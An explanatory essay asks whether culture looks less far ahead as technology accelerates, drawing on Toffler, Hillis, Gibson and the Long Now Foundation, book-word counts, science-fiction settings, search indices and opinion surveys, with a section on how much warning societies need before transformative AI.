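# Technological Change and Attention to the Future: Does Culture Lag, and What Does That Mean for Preparing for Advanced AI?

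## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

Since the 1960s, a number of writers, many of them close to the technology industry or to science fiction, have argued that technology is changing faster than ever while the culture around it looks less and less far ahead. The American computer designer Danny Hillis made the second part of this argument in 1993. He wrote that when he was a child, people talked about what would happen by the year 2000, and that thirty years later they still did. The future had been "shrinking by one year per year for my entire life". The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that Hillis co-founded, reprints the remark in its account of its origins.

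If people never look past one fixed date, their time horizon (the furthest point in the future they take into account) shrinks by a year every year. The year 2000 was 37 years away in 1963 but only seven years away in 1993. In *The Millennium Clock*, an essay for the magazine *Wired*, Hillis (1995) added that 2005 was still too far away to plan for and 2030 too far away even to think about. He partly blamed the calendar, since the three zeros of 2000 made a convenient barrier. But if the calendar were the only cause, the horizon should have moved much further out after 2000, with 2100 as the new landmark.

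The novelist William Gibson, author of *Neuromancer*, thinks people talk about the next century less than they used to. He told the BBC that people invoked the 21st century all through the 20th, and asked how often anyone now invoked the 22nd (reported in Spicer (2020), *'Future fatigue' is putting people off the 22nd century*). He made the same point about the 22nd century to the magazine Canadian Art: "You never hear it mentioned; you scarcely ever see it in print."

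Hillis and Gibson were both giving impressions and had not counted anything. Gibson's comparison also needs some care, because the 22nd century was eighty years away in 2020. The fair comparison is with talk of the 21st century in 1920 rather than in 1985, when the new century was close.

### From future shock to the Long Now Foundation

The worry is older than either remark. Alvin Toffler, an American journalist, spent several years covering the US Congress. In a 1994 interview with New Scientist, excerpted on the blog Afflictor, he recalled that the contraceptive pill, near-universal television and commercial jet travel had all arrived between 1955 and 1960, and that the political system had seemed blind to them. He then wrote a 1965 article for the magazine Horizon, "The Future as a Way of Life", in which he coined the term "future shock". In the article's central thought experiment, quoted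 in Boing Boing's *Why all of us need to be futurists* (2016), Toffler imagined suddenly moving an entire society, "including its weakest, least intelligent, and most traditional members", into a new world, which he expected to cause mass disorientation.

Toffler published *Future Shock* in 1970, after five years of interviews. He modelled future shock on culture shock, the bewilderment of a traveller who has lost the familiar cues of home. In future shock the cues disappear at home, because people have met "too much change in too short a time". He called this a real sickness, while admitting that no medical index listed it. In APF Compass' *Future Shock Revisited* (2015), the futurist Andy Hines wrote that there were compelling cases for and against that diagnosis, though he thought people had proved more adaptable than Toffler expected.

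Toffler's second idea has lasted better. He borrowed the term "cultural lag" from the sociologist William Ogburn, who used it for the delay between a change in technology and the adjustment of the laws and customs that depend on it. Toffler added another lag, between the pace of change around people and the limited pace at which they can respond. He thought governments had this problem too, and quoted the British social scientist Geoffrey Vickers, who warned that change was accelerating "without a corresponding acceleration in the rate at which further responses can be made". Toffler complained that most planners still regarded a forecast of one or two years as long-range.

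Yet he also noted that new institutes, journals and university courses for studying the future were appearing from Oslo to Caracas, some with a fifty-year horizon. He saw them as society's own corrective to acceleration. So in 1970 the best-known writer on acceleration thought it was leading people, at least specialists, to pay more attention to the future.

Toffler had feared that the future was arriving too soon for people to bear, but by the 1990s Hillis and his friends feared that people had stopped looking at it. Hillis proposed a mechanical clock that would tick once a year and run for 10,000 years. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The 10,000 Year Clock*, he first suggested the idea in an email to friends. In 1996 some of those friends, led by Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, incorporated the foundation to build the clock and to promote long-term thinking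 and responsibility. The musician Brian Eno named the foundation. Peter Schwartz, a business futurist on the board, proposed the span of 10,000 years, roughly the time since the last ice age ended and farming began. The foundation writes years with five digits, as in 01998. Its first prototype of the clock struck twice on New Year's Eve 1999.

Brand (1998) supplied the causal argument in *The Clock of the Long Now*, an interview with the website Edge. He argued that fast change makes the future unpredictable, and that people feel no responsibility for what they cannot predict. As an example, he said that even the next ten months of the Web were hard to forecast, while one could say a fair amount about farming a century ahead. A few months later he told Baldwin and Baldwin (1999), in *Founder of The Well is on The Clock*, that history had accelerated so fast "that we've lost track of the future".

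Elsewhere the Long Now Foundation was less sure of the cause. Its founding statement lists the acceleration of technology as one of several possibilities, along with the short horizons of markets, politicians' focus on the next election, and the distractions of multitasking. Any of the other three could make a society think less far ahead even if technology stopped changing.

Gibson largely agrees with the observation but expresses little regret. In a 2010 talk excerpted in The New Atlantis, he asked whether Toffler's future shock had given way to "Future Fatigue". He said the capital-F Future of his youth, either a crystal city or a radioactive wasteland, had been "a cult, if not a religion", and he was content to see it go. Spicer quotes him describing the loss as a kind of maturity. So it is possible to accept that people look ahead less and still deny that anything has gone wrong.

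### Three quantities in "attention to the future"

Claims that "the future" is shrinking, fading or disappearing involve at least three separate quantities, but writers on this subject tend to describe them as one event.

The amount of attention is how much a person or a society thinks about the future, whether near or distant. A parent who plans the week's meals, the school run and next month's rent spends hours thinking about the future but seldom looks more than a month ahead.

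Distance is the time horizon, or how far ahead people think. A 25-year-old who signs a pension form and then forgets about it has thought forty years ahead, but only for about ten minutes.

Expected difference is how unlike the present a person thinks the future will be. Suppose two couples take out the same thirty-year mortgage after worrying about it for the same number of weeks. One couple assumes their street, jobs and commute will stay roughly the same, while the other expects the office to close and the river to rise.

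How far ahead people look and how much change they expect can move in opposite directions. Hillis tells the story, possibly a legend, of a builder at New College, Oxford, who planted oaks in 1386 so that carpenters could replace the dining hall's beams centuries later. The builder looked far ahead but expected almost nothing to change, since there would still be a hall and it would still need oak. Hillis was in the reverse position in 1995. He could not see past the turn of the century because he expected so much to happen there. Graphs of population, carbon dioxide and computer memory all seemed to him to shoot upward towards a "Singularity", a point beyond which nothing familiar would remain.

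Gibson's "more stuff", by contrast, is a future not very different from now. People quote both remarks to make the same complaint, but the remarks describe nearly opposite states of mind, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

Toffler remarked that when change speeds up, next year is in effect closer than next month used to be. If the pace of change doubles, the next ten years hold as much change as twenty did before, so someone whose horizon has dropped from twenty years to ten is still looking ahead to the same amount of change. A shorter horizon may therefore be a sensible adjustment, but not for pensions, forests or nuclear waste, which still need planning over the same number of years.

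Caring about future people is different from all three. Hillis wrote, "I cannot imagine the future, but I care about it," which is not a contradiction. A grandmother may put her great-grandchildren's welfare above her own without picturing the world they will live in, and a novelist may spend years imagining the 24th century without caring about anyone who will be alive then. So a survey that finds strong concern for future generations doesn't show whether people think about them often, or at all.

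Hope about the future is also separate from attention to it. In support of Gibson, Spicer cites polls on pessimism, including a 2015 YouGov survey in which 4% of people in Britain thought things were improving, against 41% in China. But these polls measure optimism, and pessimists may think about the future constantly.

### Four statements that can be tested separately

The general claim bundles together four statements:

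1. Technology is speeding up.
2. Attention to the future is falling, in amount, distance or expected difference.
3. The speed-up of technology causes the fall in attention.
4. The gap between the two leaves societies unprepared for what technology brings.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. Attention to the future could be falling because of elections and stock markets, as the Long Now founders partly suspected. Societies could also be unprepared even if attention had never fallen, because a fixed amount of foresight covers less of the future as change speeds up.

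The literature behind the causal claim includes a case that is hard to reconcile with it. Rose (2008), in *The Future Is So Yesterday*, quotes Hillis telling the Washington Post that Americans no longer pictured 2050 as they had pictured 2001 in 1960, because technology was moving too fast to extrapolate. (2001 was 41 years away in 1960, and 2050 was 42 years away in 2008.) In the same interview, Hillis described China and India as "very future-oriented". Both countries were changing very fast. If rapid change alone made the future hard to picture, people there should have stopped picturing it before Americans did.

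Kevin Kelly, another founding board member of the Long Now, offers a possible resolution in *The Future Doesn’t Matter*, a post on his blog The Technium. He argues that for most of history, people grew old in the world they were born into and had no reason to wonder about the future. In his account, interest began when change became visible within a lifetime, then collapsed in the early 2000s when change became too fast to contemplate. Acceleration would therefore first raise attention to the future and later lower it. The idea is plausible, but a rise followed by a fall can fit almost any observation unless someone specifies the turning point in advance.

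Even the claim that technology is speeding up, which many people consider obvious, has had serious opponents from the start. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", answered Toffler in July 1971 in *Future Shock* (1971), a computer file that appears to be unpublished and has the same title as Toffler's book. He distinguished the pace of science and technology from the pace of change in how people live. A nuclear power station is a great technical advance, he pointed out, but makes no difference to the person who presses the light switch.

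McCarthy thought technology had changed daily life fastest between about 1890 and 1930, when electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio came into common use. He considered the innovations that had impressed Toffler in Washington minor, because mass air travel had changed society less than mass rail travel had almost a century earlier, television had only strengthened what radio began, and middle-class women had had adequate contraception since the 1920s. The stress of the late 1960s was real, but McCarthy attributed it to social and political change that people mistook for technological change. He expected technology to start changing daily life rapidly again within five to ten years.

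His list is as selective as Toffler's, and he played down the pill in particular, but the distinction still holds. Someone who counts patents or measures computer speeds may reach the opposite conclusion about a decade from someone who counts changes in an ordinary household's week, and both may be right.

### Transformative AI and the length of the warning

The argument over technology in general matters less if a single technology can change society fast enough on its own. Many people now think artificial intelligence can. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a lecture at Oxford on how to deal with AI's success. He published it in May 2026 in *Import AI 458*, under the title "Explore the future, or retreat from the present" (Clark, 2026).

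"Transformative AI" means AI that would change society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The American funder Open Philanthropy introduced the term in 2016, with the agricultural revolution as a second comparison. LessWrong's *Transformative AI* explains that the term refers to effects, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" refer to what a system can do.

Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most people who encountered the definition of transformative AI took it to mean something much smaller, such as the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. To correct them, he charted six measures of human wellbeing and power across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than the changes that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or either world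 war. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone, in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also discuss lesser degrees of transformation. Mass surveillance that permanently strengthened authoritarian governments would be a grave change, but it would fall far short of the change that followed the Industrial Revolution.

A change of that size would test any society, and how badly depends on the time between a credible warning and the technology's arrival. Let W be that time in years, D the delay before the public and governments take the warning seriously, and R the time they then need to pass laws, retrain people and build institutions. The society is ready in time only if D + R is no greater than W.

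Suppose, for illustration, that a society needs ten years to take a warning seriously and another fifteen to respond. With forty years of warning it would be ready fifteen years early, but with ten it would be fifteen years late, despite being no more short-sighted. Even if everyone took the ten-year warning seriously on the first day, the response would finish five years after the technology arrived. To be ready in time, the society would also have to respond faster or have spotted the signs sooner, which a longer time horizon would help it do.

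Being late does little harm when a technology is minor or easy to withdraw. A city that is slow to regulate electric scooters will see some injuries before it writes the rules. With transformative AI, society may also have less time to prepare than it seems. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of such AI by 2036, and Muehlhauser notes that this did not mean the full effects would be visible by then, only that they might be more or less locked in. If so, society would have to prepare before most people had seen the change for themselves.

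## Do books, films and searches look less far ahead than they used to?

If a longer time horizon gives a society more time to prepare, it matters whether horizons have shrunk. Hillis and Gibson relied on impressions, but others have counted words in millions of books, noted the years in which science fiction stories are set, and compared how often people search online for next year and for last year. Most of these counts are only indirect evidence of whether horizons have shrunk, and the best-known one concerns attention to the past rather than the future.

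### How quickly books forget a year

In *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books*, Michel, Shen and colleagues (2011) analyzed 5,195,769 books scanned by Google, about 4% of all books ever published. For each publication year, they divided the number of times a word appeared by the total number of words in that year's books. They could count a year such as "1951" in the same way, so they traced how often books mentioned each year from 1875 to 1975, both before and after that year.

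The curves for different years have similar shapes. Authors rarely mentioned 1951, for example, until shortly before it began. Mentions soared that year, stayed high for three years, halved over the next fifteen and then declined slowly. Mentions of later years fell faster. Those of 1880 took 32 years to fall to half their peak, while those of 1973 took only ten. "We are forgetting our past faster with each passing year," Michel and colleagues wrote. Long Now took the result as a sign of growing "presentism", a culture's tendency to treat the present as its main frame of reference.

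A presentist culture neglects both the past and the future, but these half-lives cover only the past. They measure how quickly mentions of a year decline after it ends. A society could largely stop writing about 1973 by 1983 and still write often about 2050.

The part of each curve before the peak would measure foresight. One could compare how often books from 1960 mentioned 1990 with how often books from 1990 mentioned 2020, leaving out 2000 because it is a round number. If Hillis was right, the books from 1990 should mention 2020 much less often than the books from 1960 mentioned 1990. Michel and colleagues reported half-lives only for the years after the peak.

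They also found that the typical invention from 1800 to 1840 took over 66 years to reach a quarter of its peak frequency in books, while the typical invention from 1880 to 1920 took 27. This supports the claim that technology was spreading faster, at least up to the period that McCarthy considered the fastest, but it doesn't measure whether people were looking ahead.

Even the faster forgetting may be an artefact of which books Google scanned. In *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) pointed out that the collection resembles a library with one copy of each book. A bestseller therefore counts no more than a monograph few people read, while a prolific author counts many times over. For example, Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and "Lanny" is more common than "Hitler" in Google's English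 fiction for most of the Second World War.

The mix of books also changed. Most came from university libraries, and scientific writing took up a growing share over the 20th century. To see how this affected the word counts, Pechenick and colleagues compared decades using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if two decades use each word at the same rate and 1 if they share no words. If all words were equally common and writers replaced a tenth of them with new ones, it would be 0.1. Because the divergence is a sum of contributions from individual words, the researchers could rank words by how much each contributed to the difference between decades.

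Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the two biggest contributors were the opening and closing bracket, and nineteen of the top thirty were recent years, such as 1979. This is what one would expect from academic citations. A journal article from 1975 may cite a lot of work from 1973, but an article from 1990 will mostly cite newer work. As journals make up more of the collection, mentions of each year will peak higher and fade sooner, even if the rest of the culture stays the same.

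Google's first attempt at a fiction-only collection did not solve the problem, because it was full of medical journals. The second version, from 2012, is much cleaner. In it, mentions of a year still rise and fall in the familiar way, but later years don't peak higher than earlier ones. Pechenick and colleagues therefore attributed the faster forgetting to science rather than culture. Their work puts the original finding in serious doubt but doesn't refute it, because they didn't publish half-lives for the fiction.

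### Words for progress

Talk of progress is closer to the subject, because people who write about progress usually expect more of it. *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress* (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2024) used such talk to test a theory of the economic historian Joel Mokyr. He argues that a new belief in the usefulness of science, spread by thinkers such as Francis Bacon and Isaac Newton, helped bring about Britain's Industrial Revolution.

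The four economists started with 420,081 volumes from HathiTrust, a digital library run by American universities. Removing duplicates left 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They gave each work a progress score, which was the share of its words that were "progress", "advance", "improvement", "rise", "stride", "amelioration" or "betterment". They left out "development", "headway" and "boost" because the Oxford English Dictionary has no record of them before 1643, the year they gave for Newton's birth.

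They also sorted the works by vocabulary. A statistical model identified sixty groups of words that tended to appear in the same volumes, and the economists used these groups to score how scientific, religious or economic each volume's vocabulary was. The scores depend on the words used, not the subject matter, and Newton's *Principia* scored as the most religious of the sixteen famous works they placed on this scale.

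Average progress scores rose during the 17th century. Works that mixed scientific with economic language scored highest, and their scores rose mostly in the 18th century before levelling off. Purely scientific works scored average or below. Works that used industrial vocabulary, which the economists took from the indexes of a Victorian machinery handbook, also scored high, especially if they mixed science and economics.

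To check whether their result merely reflected a more cheerful tone, the economists reran the analysis with a list of optimistic words. They got nearly the opposite pattern, so talk of progress and general optimism can change independently, at least in old books.

There are several reasons for caution. Few books survive from before 1650, although dropping them made little difference to the results. The method ignores context, so it counts the "rise" of bread prices and the "advance" of an army as progress. An author may praise past improvements without having any view of the future. The dating is also unsettled. The version published in The Quarterly Journal of Economics (Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues, 2026) expands the sample to 264,443 works. Its abstract dates the progress-minded language of industrial works from the 18th century instead of the 17th, and the separation of scientific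 and religious language from the mid-18th century instead of the late 17th.

The study shows that a culture's talk of progress can change a great deal, and here the change seems to have begun before industry grew rapidly. The study stops at 1900, so it can't show a recent decline.

In 2024, the Financial Times columnist John Burn-Murdoch extended the count to the present in *Is the west talking itself into decline?*, using Google's collection instead. He first added Spain, and found that talk of progress took off in British books about two centuries before it did in Spanish ones, much as the British economy pulled ahead. He also found that in the west, words for progress, improvement and the future had become about 25% less common since the 1960s, while words for threats, risks and worries had become several times more common. Burn-Murdoch thinks this change in language may be holding back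 economic growth.

This figure comes closest to supporting Hillis and Gibson, but it has no baseline. The linguist Mark Liberman explained the problem in Language Log's *Lexico-cultural decay?* (2018), a reply to a writer who had used Google's data to argue that Christian vocabulary was dying out in America. Words for virtues had become rarer, but so had "pew", "spire", "stairway", "roof" and "eaves". Americans have presumably not lost interest in roofs, so a word's decline in the data doesn't by itself show that people care less about what it names.

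Part of the explanation is the large increase in scientific writing. Another part may be that scanning errors and strings of numbers also count as words, which lowers the share of real ones. "Pew" appeared 16,819 times in the books of 1900 and 27,767 times in those of 2000, but its share fell because the total word count more than tripled.

As a rough test, Liberman had a program pick ten words at random from Dickens's novels, and compared their frequency in the first and second halves of the 20th century. Eight of the ten had become rarer. The median change, which Liberman didn't calculate, was a fall of about 25%.

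That matches the decline Burn-Murdoch reported. The match doesn't prove much, because ten words are very few, the periods differ, and words taken from Dickens were likely to include some, like "squibs", that were going out of fashion. But "narrow" is an ordinary word, and its use fell by 24%. Until someone compares the progress words with a large set of ordinary ones, a drop of a quarter could mean very little.

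A better test would use a collection with a steadier mix of sources. Liberman mentions one, the Corpus of Historical American English, in which "God" became slightly more common over the 20th century.

The column also gives a single figure for words about progress, improvement and the future, so talk of the future could have held steady while talk of improvement fell sharply.

The increase in threat words is harder to dismiss, because a general drift towards rarer words can't make a word several times more common. Scientific writing could still explain the increase, since "risk" is a technical term in medicine and finance. But even a real increase would not show that people look ahead less, because someone who worries about floods in 2060 is thinking decades ahead.

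### When science fiction takes place

We can measure how far ahead science fiction looks more directly, by subtracting the year a story came out from the year it is set. The website io9 did this in *A Chart that Reveals How Science Fiction Futures Changed Over Time* for over 250 books, films, television programmes and comics from 1880 to 2010. It counted anything up to 50 years ahead as the near future, 51 to 500 years as the middle future, and anything later as the far future. These boundaries were partly subjective, and the middle range was made wide enough to include *Star Trek*.

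The middle future was the most popular setting overall, and many of those stories were set 100 to 200 years ahead. Far-future stories peaked in the 1930s. Near-future stories were unusually common in the 1900s and the 1980s, and gradually became more common after the 1940s. In the 1990s, the cartoon *Futurama* was one of the few far-future stories in the sample. Far-future stories became more common again in the 2000s, often with characters who were no longer quite human.

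The long drift towards the near future fits what Hillis wrote in 1993. Gibson's 2010 remarks about "Future Fatigue" fit less well, because other science fiction writers had looked further ahead in the 2000s than in the 1990s.

Neither result is strong. The 250 works average about nineteen per decade over thirteen decades, so a single story changes a decade's percentages by about five points, and three or four can make a spike. io9 called its conclusions preliminary and asked for more data.

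*who killed the world?*, a data-based visual essay on the website The Pudding, uses a much larger sample, though only of films and television programmes. It covers the 200 science fiction titles with the most user votes on the film database IMDb for each decade from the 1950s to the 2020s. The author used the AI model ChatGPT 4o to answer a set of questions about each plot, and checked samples of the answers against synopses.

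In the 1950s only a few of these stories took place in the future. Most brought a monster or other mysterious threat into the audience's own time. The share set in the future, usually the near future, has grown steadily since. These worlds are also more likely to be dystopian or to have survived a catastrophe, and more of them suffer from extreme inequality. The heroes still tend to improve matters by the end, but they start from a worse position.

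On screen, the typical distance into the future has probably grown, because the stories that those near futures replaced mostly took place in the present. *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an artificial intelligence, is set only a little way ahead, but that is still further than a film about aliens landing in the present day.

The Pudding's sample has its own bias because IMDb's users vote now. The list for the 1950s consists of films that people still watch or remember, which may not be typical of what audiences saw at the time. The author also concedes that some of the questions were subjective, such as whether a story comments on current social issues. Whether a story takes place in the future is less subjective, so that part of the result is probably sound.

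The date of a story may reveal little about how far ahead its author was looking. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Near Future*, many early writers used a distant date simply to put the action somewhere else. The encyclopedia cites Jane Loudon's 1827 novel *The Mummy! A Tale of the 22nd Century* as an example of a setting with no real connection to the present, so its date doesn't show that she was more forward-looking than Gibson's contemporaries. In 1888 Edward Bellamy set his ideal society in the year 2000, and in 1911 the inventor and editor Hugo Gernsback set a technological romance in 2660.

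The encyclopedia also describes the near future as the frightening one, because readers may have to live in it. It says that realistic fiction about the near future is scarce and that most writers prefer "hypothetical futures which lie safely beyond the personal event-horizon". The latest novels it discusses are from 1990, so it can't settle what has happened since. But if it is right about why writers avoid the near future, a shift from galactic empires to the flooded cities of 2050 would mean stories looked less far ahead but made audiences think harder about what is coming.

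### Searches for next year

Search records cover what ordinary people look up, not just what authors and studios produce. In 2012 Tobias Preis and three colleagues used Google's records to calculate a "future orientation index" for each country by dividing the number of searches for the coming year by the number for the previous year. According to *Searching Choices*, they compared searches for "2011" and "2009" made during 2010 in the 45 countries with more than five million internet users. Almost every country writes years in the same digits, so language hardly affects the comparison.

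If people in one country search for "2011" six million times and "2009" five million times during 2010, the country's index is 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2. An index above 1 means more searches for next year than for last year. *Examining the Relationship Between Past Orientation and US Suicide Rates* inverted the ratio for American states and found an average of 1.071, or about 0.93 on Preis's index. Searches in the typical state therefore leaned slightly towards the past.

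Preis and his colleagues found that richer countries had higher scores. The correlation with GDP per head was 0.78, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the countries fall on a straight line.

However, a country can get a high score either because its people search for next year a lot or because they search for last year very little. Suppose people in the country in the example and in a second country each search for "2010" ten million times. If people in the second country search for "2011" three million times and for "2009" two and a half million times, its index is also 1.2, although they show half as much interest in the coming year.

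*Characterizing the Time-Perspective of Nations with Search Engine Query Data* (Noguchi, Stewart and colleagues, 2014) compared searches for next year and searches for last year separately with searches for the current year. On these measures, the first country would score 0.6 for the future and 0.5 for the past, and the second 0.3 and 0.25. Across 43 countries from 2008 to 2011, richer countries searched more for next year and less for last year. Preis's original index had a slightly weaker correlation with wealth in these data (0.70) than in his own.

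Noguchi and colleagues also tried to measure how far ahead people look, using the timing of searches for the next year. They treated the horizon as long if searches for "2012" were spread evenly over 2011, and short if they bunched up in December. After accounting for their other measures, they found no statistically significant relationship between this one and GDP per head. The link with wealth is therefore better established for how much attention people pay to the future than for how far ahead they look. The horizon measured here is also at most two years, and some of the searches may have had little to do with foresight, since a person who types "2012" in November may just want a calendar.

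The index is no use as evidence of decline. It compares countries over a few years, and it doesn't show whether wealth encourages people to look ahead or looking ahead makes them wealthy. Noguchi and colleagues also rescaled their scores within each year to run from 0 to 1, which makes countries easy to compare but would hide any change that affected all of them together.

Recent work on the news has a similar limitation. *Uncovering Temporal Framing in the News* (Mahmoud, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) studied how journalists use time to persuade. Annotators read 458 English and German articles from September 2024 to September 2025 and marked sentences that appealed to, for example, urgency, nostalgia or doubt about the future. They found such appeals in 2,365 of 20,659 sentences, or about one in nine. The share in ordinary news is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately chose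 many opinion pieces.

None of their eight categories records how far ahead a journalist is looking. "The next 48 hours are critical" and "we have thirty years to save the ice sheets" would both count as urgency. The scheme could still reveal a trend if someone applied it to newspapers from 1975, but a single year of articles can't show one.

### Which of the three quantities has fallen?

These studies show no measurable fall across the culture as a whole in how much attention people pay to the future, how far ahead they look, or how different they expect the future to be. The amount of attention may even have increased, given the growing share of films set in the future and the spread of words for risk. The best evidence for a decline is that io9's stories moved closer to the present between the 1940s and the 1990s, but that trend rests on about twenty works per decade and reversed in the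 2000s. None of the studies measured how different from the present people expected the future to be, although The Pudding's ruined worlds suggest that people did not expect everything to stay the same.

Talk of progress seems to have become rarer in books, though the decline may be no larger than that of ordinary words in the same books. Even if the full 25% decline is real, it would mainly show less hope about the future rather than less attention to it.

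## How far ahead do people think, and how much do they care?

Books, films and search records are indirect evidence of what people think about the future. Surveys are more direct because researchers can ask people. But most surveys on this subject ran only once, so they are better evidence of how far ahead people look than of whether that distance has changed.

### How far ahead people look

Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad (2006) surveyed 572 people in 24 countries online for *Cognitive representations of the future*. When respondents heard the word "future", they thought of a point 15 years ahead on average, with a median of 10 years. Their ability to imagine the future went "dark" at around 15 to 20 years. People who fill in a questionnaire about the future are probably more interested in it than most, so the general public may not think even that far ahead.

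In 2017 the Institute for the Future, a Californian non-profit, asked 2,818 American adults how often they thought about things that might happen five, ten and thirty years ahead. Its research director, Jane McGonigal, reported the answers in the Slate article *Our Puny Human Brains Are Terrible at Thinking About the Future*.

| Distance | Think about it at least once a week | Think about it less than once a year or never |
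|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 35% | 27% |
| 10 years | 29% | 36% |
| 30 years | 17% | 53% |

The 53% includes 32% who said they never thought about the future thirty years ahead. But about one American in six thought about it every week, so an average of how far ahead people think would hide large differences between them.

Age made a large difference. Among older people, 75% rarely or never thought thirty years ahead, and many explained that they didn't expect to be alive then. A country's average horizon could therefore shrink just because its population is ageing, even if people of each age look as far ahead as before. Having children or grandchildren made no difference. That is surprising if people look ahead mainly for their descendants' sake, but it fits the earlier point that people can care about the future without thinking about it.

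People still seem to give the future a lot of attention, though mostly the near future. Baumeister, Hofmann and colleagues (2020), in *Everyday Thoughts in Time*, contacted people at random moments and asked about their most recent thought. People often reported thoughts about the future but rarely about the past. In a similar study, *Prospective memories in the wild*, 32% of thoughts concerned the future, 47% the present and 6% the past. According to the review *Spontaneous and deliberate future thinking*, thoughts of the future that come to mind unprompted are often about later the same day or the next few days.

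The same person may also look further ahead for some decisions than for others. Bruine de Bruin, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Time Horizons Vary Between Financial Decisions*, found that Americans looked further ahead when planning their saving than when planning their spending. For spending, the median answer was the "next few months".

### Has the distance changed?

The 2006 and 2017 surveys can't show whether attention to the future has declined. Tonn and colleagues asked what the word "future" brought to mind, while the Institute for the Future asked how often people thought about fixed distances into the future. The first survey also had respondents from 24 countries, and the second had only Americans. To detect a trend, researchers would have to ask similar samples the same question at different dates.

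The General Social Survey's *anomia4* item comes close to measuring how much people care about the future. Interviewers asked Americans whether a person nowadays had to "live pretty much for today and let tomorrow take care of itself". Of those who gave an opinion, 43% agreed in 1973, 44% in 1974 and 47% in 1976, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Japan's Institute of Statistical Mathematics has published responses to the same statement from seven countries. In the American survey, from 1988, 55% agreed.

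These figures seem to show people's time horizons shrinking in the decades Hillis was writing about. However, the 1988 survey let people agree or disagree "to some extent", while the earlier ones let them only agree or disagree, and that difference alone could have changed some answers. The statement is also about what a person *has* to do, so someone who has just lost a job may agree with it while worrying about next year more than ever. The figures also end in 1988, so they can't show what happened after the Web arrived.

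The differences between countries are larger than the American change. In 1987, 72% of people in Britain agreed with the statement but only 25% in France. Technology is unlikely to have been changing almost three times as fast in Britain, so something else probably explains most of the gap, perhaps including how the statement was translated.

### Disliking the future and ignoring it

Questions about mood are much more common, and people often treat the answers as evidence about attention. In the summer of 2025, Pew Research Center asked 9,916 American adults when they would live if they could choose, and 45% chose the past, 40% the present and 14% the future (*Far more Americans say they'd like to live in the past*). Pew introduced the question by saying that some people wish they lived at another time (*American Trends Panel Wave 175*, 2025). That may have encouraged people to choose a time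 other than the present, but it didn't favour the past or the future.

A person may prefer 1985 to 2075 because they have thought hard about 2075. Similarly, someone who turns down a job in another city after months of reading about its rents, schools and crime has paid that city more attention than someone who would happily move anywhere. When Pew asked people how they felt when they thought about the future, 68% said hopeful and 60% said scared. At least 28% must have felt both, which would be surprising if the public had stopped thinking about the future.

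Optimism about the future also depends on politics. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say the country's best years are behind us* reports that in December 2025, 59% of Americans thought the country's best years were behind it and 40% thought they were ahead. Democrats were more pessimistic than Republicans. In 2014, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more pessimistic, and 57% of Democrats thought the best years were ahead, compared with 34% in 2025. Pew warns that the two surveys used different methods, but this is unlikely to explain the reversal between the parties.

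The overall majority isn't stable either. Marist Poll's *America 250, July 2026* (2026) found that in June 2026, 53% of Americans said the nation's best days were ahead and 45% said they were behind. Two months earlier, Pew had found 48% optimistic and 51% pessimistic about the country in 2050. Smith, Cooperman and Deane (2026) report in *On the Country's 250th Anniversary, the American People Are in a Sour Mood* that expectations had improved since 2023, which doesn't fit a steady loss of faith in the future. For example, the share who expected a stronger economy in 2050 had risen by eleven percentage points.

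The best evidence that mood and attention are separate comes from Finland, where the public innovation fund Sitra has run the same survey every two years since 2019. The survey defines the future as the next 10 to 20 years, which is further ahead than most polls look. In 2023, 87% of Finns said they were interested in the future (Solovjew-Wartiovaara, *Futures Barometer*, 2023), and in 2025, 85% did (Sitra, *Futures Barometer 2025*, 2025).

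*Tulevaisuusbarometri 2025* (Rekola, Tuori and Vahti, 2025) shows that over the same two years, the share of people who expected Finland's future to be better than the present fell from 29% to 18%, while the share who expected it to be worse rose from 28% to 47%. Interest in the future hardly changed, which suggests that pessimism didn't make people pay less attention to it. But it is easy to say one is interested, and the survey doesn't record how often people think 10 to 20 years ahead.

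There is some evidence on the other side. Tonn and colleagues found that people who thought more about the future also tended to imagine it more clearly and to be more optimistic about it. Gloomy people may avoid the subject, or people who imagine the future clearly may find more in it to like, and a single survey isn't enough to tell which. But the same respondents tended to worry more about the future than about the present while thinking about it less, so worry and thought don't always go together.

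The Finnish and American polls also barely measure how much people expect the future to differ from the present, because they count people as pessimists whether they expect slightly slower economic growth or the collapse of civilisation.

### How many generations should count?

Concern for future people is a separate matter. For *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (2026), Law, Young and Syropoulos surveyed two samples of about 500 Americans each, with quotas for age, gender, race and party. The first group gave their own views, and the second guessed what other Americans thought.

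The psychologists defined a generation as everyone born within a 25-year period. They asked people how many future generations society should keep in mind when making collective decisions, and how many generations elected officials should keep in mind when making laws. They also asked people to place the present generation and each of the next fifty in a set of circles, from an inner circle of moral concern (3 points) to outside the moral boundary (0 points). A person's "indifference point" was the generation at which their score reached zero and stayed there.

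| Average number of generations | People's own answers | Guesses about other Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference point | 28.1 | 21.1 |
| Society should keep in mind | 16.8 | 13.3 |
| Elected officials should keep in mind | 15.6 | 12.6 |

The average American thus claimed at least some moral concern for people living about 700 years from now, and wanted officials to consider people living nearly 400 years from now. On all three questions, people underestimated how many generations others cared about.

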